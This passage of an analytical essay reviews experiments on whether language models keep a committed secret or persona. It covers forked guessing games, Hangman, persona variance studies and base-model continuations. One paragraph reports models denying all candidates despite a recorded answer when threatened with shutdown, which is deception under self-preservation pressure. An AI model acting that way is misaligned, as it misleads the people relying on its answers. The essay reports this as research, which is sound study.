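An honest player with a number in mind says yes to "Is it 3?" only if the number is 3, so the probability of a yes is the probability that the player picked 3. The player picks exactly one number, so the ten probabilities sum to one, even if the player favors some numbers. The only other condition is that the choice doesn't depend on which question comes next. The same reasoning applies to speakers. In the example with the teacher, the programmer and the teenager, honest answers to "Are you a teacher?" and the matching questions about the other two should be yes at rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

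Huang and colleagues derive the rule for a player who has settled on a number, and they treat departures from it as evidence that the model hasn't settled on one. But a player with no number who says yes to each question with probability 0.1 also gets a sum of one. Across ten copies of one game, the committed player says yes exactly once. The uncommitted player does so in 39 per cent of games, never says yes in 35 per cent, and says yes more than once in 26 per cent. So a sum far from one rules out honest answers from a single posterior, but a sum of one doesn't show whether the player has settled on a number.

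Most of the 17 models scored far from one. Seven scored exactly 0, among them GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, meaning they denied every number in every run. Another four scored effectively zero, including o1-Mini, whose printed score of −0.005 must be a misprint because a sum of probabilities can't be negative. Only Llama-3.1-8B (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama-3.1-405B (1.195) came close to one. The scores of o3-Mini (0.205), Llama-3.1-70B (0.465) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.64) fell in between. Neither larger size nor a reasoning step reliably brought scores closer to one.

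The sampling error on GPT-4o's score is about 0.06, so 1.085 is statistically compatible with one. But Huang and colleagues also tried that version with other ranges:

| Numbers to choose from | ESM |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.025 |
| 10 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

When there were two numbers to choose from, the model always denied both. With three, it said yes to more than two of them on average. The averages near one with seven and ten numbers look like coincidences.

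When models did say yes, they disproportionately did so to 7. This version of GPT-4o confirmed 7 in 60.5 per cent of runs, 6 in 20 per cent and 8 in 12.5 per cent, and in larger ranges it favoured numbers ending in 7, such as 17 and 37. People picking a number also choose 7 unusually often. The bias is consistent with a single posterior, which can be uneven to any degree.

Huang and colleagues then checked whether decoding was responsible. They lowered GPT-4o's temperature in steps to 0.1 and, separately, lowered its top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. The score stayed between 0.84 and 1.25, while the yes-rate for 7 rose to between 77 and 90 per cent. They concluded that decoding wasn't the cause, but they ran the check only on GPT-4o, whose score was already close to one. The other models scored zero under plain sampling, so those zeros must come from the network.

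In the check, the yes-rate for 7 was 82 per cent at a top-p of 0.1. This is odd because at that setting the program should always choose the more likely of yes and no, so every yes-rate should be either 0 or 100 per cent. Perhaps the commercial service computed slightly different probabilities from run to run, which would cause variation unrelated to personas or random draws.

Huang and colleagues explain the zeros by noting that any one guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the likelier reply. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that reported the chance faithfully would say yes a tenth of the time and score one. Instead, the models answered as if "no" were certain when it was only probable, much as text-davinci-002 put nearly all its probability on one reply about bugs. The network could still have a sensible distribution over the ten numbers, even if its yes-or-no answers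 don't reflect it.

The sum-to-one rule also assumes that the model answers honestly. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) ran a forked game of twenty questions in which the model wrote down its chosen object at every turn. Every copy inherited that record, and they asked about a different candidate in each. In the plain version, none of the three models ever denied all the candidates. When the instructions threatened the model with shutdown if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42 per cent of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27 per cent, while GPT-4o still never did. A low sum alone therefore doesn't prove that there was no object, because a model can deny every candidate even with its object on record.

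### Contradictions within a single game

A contradiction is much harder to interpret without forks. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of 200 games. When the prompt named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still did so in 72.5 per cent. GPT-4o can evidently make many mistakes about a single known object, so most of these contradictions can be explained without supposing that it had no object in mind, let alone that there were several speakers.

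Consistent answers don't show that a model chose early, either. A third experiment used a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, shuffles and discards them on instruction, and ends with a number that should match one it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts. The experimenters had scripted all of its earlier replies, so it could only have picked its numbers in the reasoning before its final answer.

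### Hangman and the simulated patient

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) compare the word a model reveals with its yes-or-no answers about the word. In their Hangman task, the model hosts the game and a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, they fork the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of five other copies, they ask whether the word is a different candidate. All five candidates fit the visible pattern of letters, and one is the word the model revealed.

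A model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the other four. Baldelli and colleagues call it over-confirmation if the model confirms the revealed word and at least one other, state substitution if it denies the revealed word but confirms another, and all denial if it rejects all five. They count a game as leakage if the word appeared in the conversation before the reveal.

The second task has the same structure. The model plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms. The candidates are illnesses that fit its answers.

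Baldelli and colleagues tested four models, all of which can write out intermediate reasoning before replying. Standard chat software deletes this reasoning between turns, so a word the model chose in its reasoning is no longer available on the next turn. The team ran each task with the reasoning deleted and with it kept, in 50 games per condition.

| Games passed | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning deleted | Patient, reasoning kept |
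|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Four existing memory systems scored at most 14 per cent in Hangman because they retrieve what the two sides said, and neither side had said the secret word. Scores rose to between 76 and 100 per cent when the software kept a short private note, updating it after each turn and putting it back into the prompt.

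In a November 2025 demonstration, Gemini 3 committed to a word in one turn but lost it in the next because of the deletion. In the first turn, the summary of its reasoning gave the word as "galaxy". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave it as "jungle", and Gemini answered no.

A low pass rate is consistent with a single posterior over words. Suppose only the five candidates are possible, all are equally likely, and each copy draws its answer independently. The model passes only if it answers yes to the revealed word, with probability 0.2, and no to the four others, with probability 0.41. Its pass rate would be 8 per cent, within the range the models achieved in Hangman with their reasoning deleted. The same model would produce over-confirmation in 12 per cent of games, state substitution in 47 per cent and all denial in 33 per cent.

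The pattern of failures is more informative. GPT-OSS 20B mostly failed by denying every candidate, particularly as the patient, and so did GPT-OSS 120B as the patient. These denials could still fit a single posterior. Baldelli and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. If the model answered directly, that would cut a 20 per cent chance of yes to about 1 per cent, and the ideal player would then deny all five words in 95 per cent of games. These models reason before they answer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

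Over-confirmation is harder to reconcile with a single posterior, and it was GPT-OSS 120B's most common failure in Hangman. Moving the fork to the second, sixth or eighth turn made little difference, with pass rates between 8 and 18 per cent and most failures still over-confirmations. If the yes-probabilities sum to one or less, independent copies can produce two or more yeses in at most about 26 per cent of games. This model's probabilities must therefore have summed to more than one, whereas those of most models in the number game summed to less than one.

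Qwen3 32B as the patient had a different problem. It often named the illness aloud, which explains why keeping its reasoning hardly helped.

### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no agent limited to the visible conversation can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Secrecy means that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible, and consistency means that every reply follows the rules for one fixed secret.

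In a game of Hangman, suppose the user has found an E in fifth place and a T in sixth, so the word could be "planet" or "basket". The user now guesses P. The rules require the agent to say yes with probability 1 if the word is "planet" and probability 0 if it is "basket". But the agent sees only the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is also the same. It must therefore break the rules for at least one of the words, even if it replies at random. The agent could avoid this by revealing more of the word, but then it wouldn't be keeping the secret.

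The proof assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either word as the secret, so it doesn't apply to a program that always chooses "planet". Such a program could answer every guess correctly from the visible text, and a user who didn't know the word was fixed would still think several words were possible. The theorem rules out making a private choice at random and keeping to it without a record.

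Real models partly resemble such a program. In the reveals collected by Baldelli and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B tended to reveal "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". When the models played patients, two of the four were strongly biased towards sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease.

The theorem doesn't rule out a model playing a single game that no one could fault. Wheeler's players satisfy every rule that a guesser can check, and they break the rules only if someone copies the game and compares the copies.

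### Whether the two questions are comparable

A defender of the posterior could say that "Reveal the word" and "Is it 'planet'?" needn't produce matching answers because they are different prompts. A post-trained model might lean towards yes because its training rewarded agreeableness, or towards no because most guesses are wrong. Either bias would distort the sums, so they wouldn't show what probability the model gives to each word.

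This objection doesn't show that the model had a word in mind, because it would then have used that word to answer both questions. In Hangman with the reasoning kept, the two prompts gave matching answers in 82 to 98 per cent of games, so the wording alone doesn't cause the mismatch. The objection also doesn't apply to the regenerated reveal, where the prompt is the same each time.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by asking only one question. Each model secretly picked one of ten numbers, or one of ten entities, and answered another model's yes-or-no questions. After every turn, Luo and colleagues copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked. GPT-4o, at temperature 0, changed its number on 43 per cent of turns and its entity on 23 per cent. It changed its pick at least once in every game,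 although a judge model found no contradictions in its visible answers.

Because the temperature is 0 and the question is fixed, sampling and wording are unlikely to explain why the model names different numbers. But each side copy contains one more answer than the last, and a posterior should change as answers accumulate. If a model's leading candidate is 40 and it has just answered that the number is above 50, it should name a different number. The rate of change that Luo and colleagues report includes these justified switches along with arbitrary ones. Their result is good evidence that the model hasn't committed to a number, but weak evidence about whether its probabilities are coherent.

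The objection is strong on coherence. A researcher could answer it by sampling both reveals and yes/no answers many times from the same fork. If the model has a single posterior and both kinds of reply reflect it accurately, the share of reveals that name "planet" should equal the yes-rate for "Is it 'planet'?", and likewise for every other word. Baldelli and colleagues took only one reveal and one answer per candidate in each game, and Huang and colleagues never asked for the number itself. Reveals alone can't test coherence, because each names a single word, so their shares always add up to one.

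### From secrets to speakers

Shanahan and colleagues compare the secret object to the role that a dialogue agent plays. They suggest that, just as the agent never settles on an object, it never settles on a single well-specified character and instead keeps a set of possible characters open. The experiments with secrets support the claim about objects well, but the claim about characters doesn't simply follow, for several reasons.

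The game requires the player to hide the object, while a speaker's character tends to show in everything they write. A page of text may leave little doubt about who is speaking, even though it would not narrow down a secret number at all.

A character can also be stable without any record in the conversation, because training can build it into the network's weights, which are the same in every copy. The program that always chooses "planet" likewise needs no memory. If Kang and colleagues are right that post-training gives a model a single consistent voice, that voice would stay the same across any number of forks, though the model could still be unable to keep a random number. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, whereas the fork experiments used post-trained ones.

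An assistant that names a piano as its secret in one copy of the conversation and a violin in another may be the same obliging character, bluffing both times. All of the variation in these games could therefore be within-persona variation.

None of these four studies forks on traits such as age, job or opinions, which would be closer to the question. Luo and colleagues test only numbers and entities, although they present their work as a test for persona-driven models. The simulated patient comes closest because an illness is a fact about the character, but the prompt tells the model to choose the illness as a secret.

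For such an experiment, the experimenter could take a text whose author is unidentified and fork it after one, five and twenty sentences. In separate copies of each fork, they would ask the author's age, job and view on some issue, many times each. If the model is inferring a speaker, the yes-rates for "Are you under 30?" and "Are you 30 or over?" should sum to one, and the answers should converge as the text gives more evidence about a trait and stay spread out where it gives none. A single character who invents details on request could pass the first test, but there would be no reason for its stated age to vary more in early forks than in later ones. A post-trained model might reply that it is an AI, so the experimenter would need a base model, or a prompt like Armstrong's that tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult.

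## Experiments that assign personas and sample each one repeatedly

Researchers can remove much of the uncertainty about the speaker by describing the speaker in the prompt. They describe several people, tell the model to answer as each one, and sample every prompt many times. Differences among continuations from the same description count as within-persona variation, and differences between the averages for different descriptions count as between-persona variation. In three studies from 2026, the between-persona share of the variation ranged from 17 to 92 per cent, largely because the researchers chose different personas and measured different things.

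### Dividing the variance

The calculation needs a number for each continuation, such as its length or its score on a questionnaire. If Y is that number and Z is the assigned persona, the law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Z]) + E[Var(Y | Z)]

where E stands for an average. Var(E[Y | Z]) is the variance of the personas' average scores, and E[Var(Y | Z)] is the variance of the scores within a persona, averaged over the personas. The law holds whatever shape the distribution of scores has. The between-persona share of the total is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

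ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The ICC was 0.64 in the earlier example of two personas answering yes-or-no questions. An ICC of 1 means each persona gets the same score in every run, while an ICC of 0 means all the personas have the same average.

The ICC depends heavily on which personas the experimenter picks, even if all of them are equally noisy. Suppose each persona's scores have a variance of 1. If two personas have averages 6 points apart, each average is 3 points from the middle, so the between-persona variance is 9 and the ICC is 9/10, or 0.90. If their averages are only 1 point apart, the between-persona variance is 0.25 and the ICC is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

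With only one sample per persona, a researcher can't separate sampling noise from differences between personas. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), a study of how a simulated population reacts to messages, describes this problem. Scores varied across the simulated people with a standard deviation of about 1.3 to 1.4, which included both kinds of variation. To isolate the sampling noise, the experimenters repeated one message 20 times on each of three simulated people.

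Repetition doesn't solve the problem completely, because an average of a few samples is still noisy. If ten personas all had the same true average and each spoke three times, their measured averages would still differ. The usual estimate of the ICC corrects for this:

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) · MS_within)

Here k is the number of samples per persona, MS_within is the variance among samples of the same persona, and MS_between is k times the variance of the personas' measured averages. On average, MS_between equals k · σ²_between + σ²_within, so subtracting MS_within removes the sampling noise term.

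### How far apart the personas are

The highest shares come from Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. A fourth condition had no persona description. They worded each description in three ways and ran every combination about 50 times, for 3,473 conversations in total. In each one, the model wrote about a typical workday and filled in a 12-item questionnaire about its own symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models that hadn't seen the description then rated the written account on a matching scale.

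Persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in self-reports and 89.5 per cent of the variance in observer ratings. The choice of model and wording explained little, which left 6.8 and 7.2 per cent for differences between runs and anything else that the statistical model omitted. The averages show why persona dominated:

| Assigned ADHD level | Self-report, mean (standard deviation) | Observer rating, mean (standard deviation) |
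|---|---|---|
| No persona | 14.7 (4.45) | 2.19 (1.75) |
| Low | 1.22 (1.51) | 0.35 (1.88) |
| Moderate | 18.5 (3.99) | 15.6 (3.82) |
| High | 29.0 (2.59) | 20.0 (2.71) |

The low and high personas' self-reports are almost 28 points apart on a 36-point scale. If the experiment had included only those two personas, the condition would have explained about 98 per cent of the variance in self-reports. With only the moderate persona and the condition without a persona, it would have explained about 17 per cent. The observer ratings for that pair are much further apart, and the condition would have explained about 84 per cent of their variance.

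The residual of about 7 per cent probably overstates how much the runs differed. The statistical model assumes that switching language models changes every persona's score by the same amount, but Gemini gave higher self-reports than Llama for the high persona (31.3 against 25.8) and lower ones for the low persona (0.02 against 2.29). Such differences are counted in the residual although they don't come from random sampling. Going by the published standard deviations, the variance within a single pairing of model and persona was about 5 per cent of the total for self-reports, and even this includes differences between the three wordings.

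The self-reports are also a rather easy test. The prompt for the high persona mentions forgotten appointments, unfinished projects and difficulty sitting still, and the questionnaire measures similar symptoms, so a model can get a high score by repeating its instructions. The observer ratings are better evidence because the raters saw only the account of the workday. Five psychologists who rated 20 of the accounts agreed closely with the models' ratings.

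In a second experiment, with conversations of 18 turns, the high persona's self-reports stayed at about 28, but its observer ratings fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the persona may have weakened, or that the later topics may have given it fewer chances to show symptoms.

### What the experiment measures

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found much lower shares when they measured style. They built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality traits. Eight post-trained models wrote three self-introductions for each persona at temperature 0.9. Xiao and colleagues then calculated the ICC for seven features of the writing: vocabulary variety, words that appear only once, hedges such as "maybe", first-person pronouns, positive emotion words, negative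 emotion words, and length.

Averaged over the seven features, the ICC ranged from 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, to 0.505 for the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B were in between, at 0.328 and 0.338. So for MiniMax-M2-Her, about 83 per cent of the variation in style was among introductions by the same persona.

These personas were far more detailed than the ADHD descriptions, but a person's country or social class doesn't determine how often they write "maybe", and the models often left out some of the assigned attributes. A keyword search found the assigned gender in 89 per cent of introductions and the country in 86 per cent, but age in only 30 per cent and social class in 23 per cent. The search could miss indirect hints, such as a job that implies a social class.

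The same personas differed much more on a personality questionnaire. Each description set each of five traits to low, neutral or high. With Qwen3-32B, personas set to high on a trait scored, on average, 13.7 standard deviations above those set to low. A gap of that size between two groups of equal size accounts for about 98 per cent of their combined variance, whereas persona explained 34 per cent of the variance in the same model's style. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists usually consider a gap of 2 standard deviations huge, so the model was exaggerating the traits.

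A high ICC doesn't mean that a model portrays individuals well, either. Qwen3-4B had the most consistent style partly because it followed a template. Only 57 per cent of its opening sentences were unique, and 13.6 per cent of its introductions opened with the same sentence apart from names and numbers. A template raises the ICC if it reduces random variation and leaves a few slots for persona details. MiniMax-M2-Her used a much wider range of openings, but it often narrated actions instead of introducing itself.

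The persona's share can be smaller still when the measure depends on other agents' behaviour. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran 214 simulations of a social network, with personas taken from real accounts on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They rotated the personas among five underlying models and counted the comments that each agent's posts received. When the network contained two models, persona explained 8.6 per cent of the variance in comments per post and the underlying model explained 10.2 per cent. With four models, the figures were 5.6 and 31.7 per cent. Much of the remaining variance came from which agents happened to see and answer each post, so it isn't an estimate of sampling noise.

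Roytburg and Ippolito could identify the persona from the posts' lexical features alone 33 per cent of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance, though they could identify the underlying model 92 per cent of the time. A persona can therefore detectably affect the wording of a text while explaining very little of the variance in an outcome such as comments.

### Comparing the model with people

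A model's run-to-run variation can be small compared with its own total variance, the variance among people, or both. Suchecki and Florès (2026) made both comparisons in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built each persona from one real respondent to the European Social Survey, using 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values. The model then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change, and they compared its answers with the real respondent's.

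To measure run-to-run variation, they put the 15 questions to GPT-5-mini for 1,000 personas, three times each. This came to 45,000 separate calls, each with one question and no memory of the others. The model's temperature was fixed at 1. For persona i, question o and repetition r, they wrote the answer as

Y_ior = μ_o + u_io + ε_ior

where μ_o is the average answer to the question, u_io is the persona's stable departure from it, and ε_ior is the variation between calls. The mean ICC was 0.825, so on average 17.5 per cent of the variance in the model's answers was within personas.

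The 12 per cent figure uses a different denominator, the variance in human answers that the 31 attributes did not predict. Suchecki and Florès set the variance of the human answers to each question at 1. On this scale, the attributes predicted 0.192 of the variance and left 0.808 unexplained. GPT-5-mini's within-persona variance averaged 0.098, which is 12 per cent of 0.808. The ratio ranged from 4.5 per cent for life satisfaction to 31.5 per cent for whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders.

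The human variance includes differences between people with the same profile, day-to-day changes in a person's answers, and measurement error. Suchecki and Florès couldn't separate these because they had only one answer per person to each question. If day-to-day changes and measurement error made up 30 per cent of the human variance, for instance, GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance would be about a third of that amount. The 12 per cent figure shows that repeated calls don't recreate the diversity among similar people, but it doesn't show that the model is more stable than one person would be.

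Their question about interest in politics shows how an ICC can mislead when almost everyone gives the same answer. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6 per cent of the personas in the main study. In the repeated calls, it gave the same answer all three times for 88.2 per cent of personas, more than for any other question. Yet this question had the lowest ICC, 0.645, because answers varied so little between personas that a few changed answers made up a large share of the total variance.

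### Why an unlabelled prompt is a different problem

These experiments give information about the p(u | c, z) term of the mixture formula, which describes how each persona answers. The experimenter sets the weights by deciding how often to run each persona. An unlabelled prompt has its own weights, p(z | c), which can change the result greatly. For the two personas whose averages are 6 points apart, equal weights give a between-persona share of 90 per cent. If an unlabelled prompt evoked one of them 99 per cent of the time, the between-persona variance would be 36 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.36, and the share would fall to 26 per cent.

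An unlabelled prompt may also evoke a persona that the experimenter never described, as in the no-persona condition of *Stable Personas*. Claude's self-reports there averaged 17.9, close to the middle of the scale, but observers rated its accounts only 2.61 on average. If these runs were a mixture of Claude's low, moderate and high personas, an observer average of 2.61 would require mostly the low persona, and the average self-report could then be no higher than about 5. No mixture fits both averages, so Claude must have been doing something else, perhaps giving noncommittal answers to the questionnaire in its ordinary assistant persona.

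Self-reports in that condition also varied much more for some models than for others. Claude's had a standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2, whose scores ranged from 0 to 17. DeepSeek might have adopted different personas in different runs, or a single persona might have answered erratically, and the scores of the assigned personas don't show which.

Describing a persona may also make it more extreme than one the model infers. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the 31 attributes produced 2.4 times as much variance as they did among the people they described. On whether children should learn obedience, the attributes explained more variance in the model's answers than the human answers had in total. Suchecki and Florès found that the model relied heavily on attributes close in meaning to the question. Its answers about obedience, for example, depended mostly on how important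 the persona rated following rules. A model that had to infer the same person from a few sentences about their garden would have no such rating to rely on, and its answers might differ much less from those of other personas.

A more basic objection is that all these experiments tested post-trained models that were following an instruction. An assistant with one stable character could play an organised person in one conversation and a forgetful one in the next, and the resulting high ICC would reflect how well it follows instructions. The results are still some use to the persona reading, because they show that a model can produce clearly different speakers and keep them fairly consistent between runs. But that a model can play a part when asked doesn't imply that it was uncertain about its part beforehand.

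### Personas within a persona

A description of a 50-year-old French accountant who enjoys hiking fits many people, some much more talkative than others. If the model portrays a different one in each run, the experimenter will record differences between speakers as variation within one persona. Suchecki and Florès make the same point about their human respondents, each of whom is one of many people who could share a profile.

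The law of total variance applies again inside each assigned persona. If W is the particular individual, then

Var(Y | Z) = Var(E[Y | Z, W] | Z) + E[Var(Y | Z, W) | Z]

Suppose responses from an assigned persona have a variance of 1, and the description leaves two individuals equally likely, one averaging 0.7 above the persona's mean and the other 0.7 below it. The variance between the individuals is 0.49, so almost half of the supposed within-persona variation would disappear if the prompt specified which one was speaking. More detailed descriptions of each individual could divide the remaining 0.51 again, with no natural stopping point, as with Kang and colleagues' cheerful and tired teachers.

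In MiniMax-M2-Her, 83 per cent of stylistic variation falls within personas, and Xiao and colleagues call this stochastic noise. It could be noise, but the model could also have imagined a different character each time it was assigned the same persona, such as a new accountant. An intraclass correlation (ICC) calculated one feature at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would need to check whether a continuation that starts talkative stays that way, and whether it has other traits that go with talkativeness. The single-question calls to GPT-5-mini can't provide this evidence.

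The long conversations in *Stable Personas* come closer, because the model filled in the questionnaire at turns 6, 12 and 18. This let Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues separate lasting differences between conversations from changes within them. In the self-reports, conversations accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variance and the residual for 2.6 per cent. In the observer ratings, the figures were 5.7 and 6.9 per cent. Conversations that began with the same description seemed to differ in lasting ways, as they would if the model had settled on a somewhat different individual in each.

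The differences between conversations may have less interesting explanations. At turn 18, the moderate persona's average self-report was 12.5 with one wording of its description and 19.2 with another, but for the high persona the first wording gave the higher average. The statistical model has no term for a wording that affects different personas differently, so it counts the effect as a difference between conversations, which could account for much of the 5.5 per cent. The raters also read all the turns so far, so their later ratings covered text they had already rated. A language model that stays consistent with its earlier words will also produce lasting differences even if it was not playing a particular individual at the start, just as early draws from Pólya's urn have lasting effects.

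In the survey data, GPT-5-mini's within-persona variance was only 0.098, compared with 0.808 among people. The two would match if the model drew a new individual from everyone who fits the profile in each call and answered as that individual would. It seems instead to answer much as a typical person with the profile would. Its answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the estimated average human answer for the profile, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' own answers. It could still be drawing a new individual each time, but only if those individuals differed from one another much less than real people do.

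Suchecki and Florès also tested less specific descriptions by removing, for each question, the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. If the model had filled in the missing attributes at random, matching their frequencies among real respondents, the overall spread of answers would have stayed the same. The remaining attributes would have predicted less of that spread, and answers to the same shortened description would have varied more.

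Instead, the total variance of the answers fell from 0.61 to 0.43 on the human scale. The part explained by the attributes fell from 0.43 to 0.23, while the unexplained part hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.20. The remaining attributes predicted only 0.18 of the 0.61 variance in the answers to the full descriptions, so filling in the missing attributes at random would have raised the unexplained part to about 0.43. GPT-5-mini's answers moved closer together when it was given less information about the speaker, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each call samples one of the people who fit the description.

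That result concerns one post-trained model answering multiple-choice questions, and a base model might behave differently. Xiao and colleagues left base models out of their experiment because these models can't reliably follow a persona instruction from a prompt alone. If a base model's introductions varied widely within an assigned persona, the experimenter couldn't tell whether they described different people who all fit the persona or whether the model had failed to follow the instruction.

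## Sorting samples by speaker when no persona is assigned

Base models don't reliably follow a description of a persona, but they can continue a conversation between strangers. Kang and colleagues used this to test their view that base models are mixtures of personas. They took real conversations from five collections, cut each one off just before a person's next turn, and had language models write that turn eight times. The prompts never described the person, although in two of the collections they listed the person's goals. Anyone sorting the eight continuations by speaker therefore has to work from the texts.

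Three of the five collections supplied 1,024 conversations each. One contains Reddit threads, and the other two, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, contain chats between people and AI systems. The remaining collections, MultiWOZ and DialOp, contain conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant or planning a day out. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Each base model received the conversation so far, ending with the next speaker's label. The post-trained models also received an instruction to continue as that user.

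### Measuring fit and variety

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that matched the human distribution exactly would have the same perplexity on human replies as on its own.

MAUVE compares a pool of human replies with a pool of model replies. A separate network turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The program then sorts the embeddings into bins, which gives a histogram P for people and a histogram Q for the model. For each blend R = αP + (1 − α)Q, it calculates

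( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

where KL is a measure of how far one distribution departs from another and c is a constant. As α goes from 0 to 1, these points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical histograms score 1. The score falls if the model writes things people rarely write, or leaves out things they do write.

The other two measures compare the eight replies to a single conversation with each other. Self-BLEU is the extent to which each reply shares word sequences with the other seven, so a low value means varied wording. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct replies there are. It uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of replies, whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ are scaled to add up to one:

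Vendi = exp(−Σᵣ λᵣ log λᵣ)

Eight unrelated replies score 8, and eight replies with nearly the same content score close to 1.

| Reddit replies | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on own text | MAUVE | Self-BLEU | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 0.079 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 0.011 | 6.4 |
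| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 0.202 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 0.012 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.314 | 3.3 |

The larger base models also had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on the two sets of chats with AI systems. Base models scored much lower on the task conversations, with 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp. On MultiWOZ, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B even scored higher than its base model (0.75 versus 0.71).

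Kang and colleagues describe the base models' perplexities on their own text and on human text as nearly equal, but on four of the five collections perplexity was always higher on the models' own text. On WildChat, Mistral-Small-24B's perplexity was 9.0 on its own text and 3.6 on human text. A perfect predictor's perplexity on human text would reflect how unpredictable people are, and no model's can be lower. So a base model whose perplexity is higher on its own text than on human text is more random than the people it imitates, at least per token. The extra randomness could come from too wide a range of speakers, or from sampling noise that builds up because an odd early token makes everything after it harder to predict.

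### Why human-like variety isn't enough

MAUVE uses one human reply and one model reply from each conversation. A model with one fixed reply to each conversation could score close to 1 if those replies were plausible human ones, even though regenerating would never change them. Self-BLEU and the Vendi score do measure variation between regenerated replies, but there is no human score to compare them with, because only one person wrote the next turn of each real conversation.

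Even a perfect match would not show whether the samples came from one speaker or several, because none of these measures accounts for who wrote what. The same eight remarks have the same Vendi score whether they come from eight people or one.

The Reddit prompts can also reveal a lot about the speaker. In one thread, the person due to reply next had already complained that other players hate the "pyro" character in a shooting game, and admitted to dying a lot. The real person then said they switch characters when frustrated. Mistral-Small-24B's base model wrote that maybe they were just disappointed at not being better. The same player could easily have written both, so some of the variation among base-model replies probably reflects the range of things one person might say next.

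### Contradictory traits in separate runs

If a prompt describes a 50-year-old woman from Leeds, she might mention her two children and her job as a nurse in one run, and be a childless accountant in another. Kang and colleagues think such contradictions arise because each run fills in the missing details differently, and they write that "This is not a model error." They add that the new details aren't stored in the original prompt or in the activations computed from it. An experimenter who wants to keep the nurse persona has to add her job to the context, or begin with a life story long enough to fit roughly one person.

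This claim follows from the mixture formula, and it agrees with the experiments on forked games, in which models rarely kept a secret they hadn't written down. But a single improviser who invents a job whenever someone asks would also contradict herself between runs. Unless the claim comes with conditions, it can be used to explain away any inconsistency.

The mixture reading sets conditions that the samples should meet. If 3 per cent of the women who fit the description are nurses, about 3 per cent of the runs should produce a nurse. The nurses should also differ from the accountants in other ways, such as their working hours and what they complain about. A woman who is a nurse in the first paragraph should still be one in the fifth. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models may lose some of a person's internal state over long contexts, and such a loss within a run is an error even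 by their standard.

### Clustering continuations

A researcher can test the last two conditions by grouping the continuations and checking whether the groups correspond to speakers. The researcher first draws several hundred continuations of one prompt by plain sampling, each long enough to provide many observations of its speaker.

The researcher then turns each text into a list of numbers. Some represent traits the speaker states, such as age or occupation, and others represent the speaker's stance on whatever the prompt raises. The rest can measure style, such as sentence length, hedges, and the use of function words like "the", "of" and "but". Clustering by meaning alone would group together two speakers who agree, even if their styles differ.

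The next step is to fit a mixture to these numbers. The usual choice is a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters:

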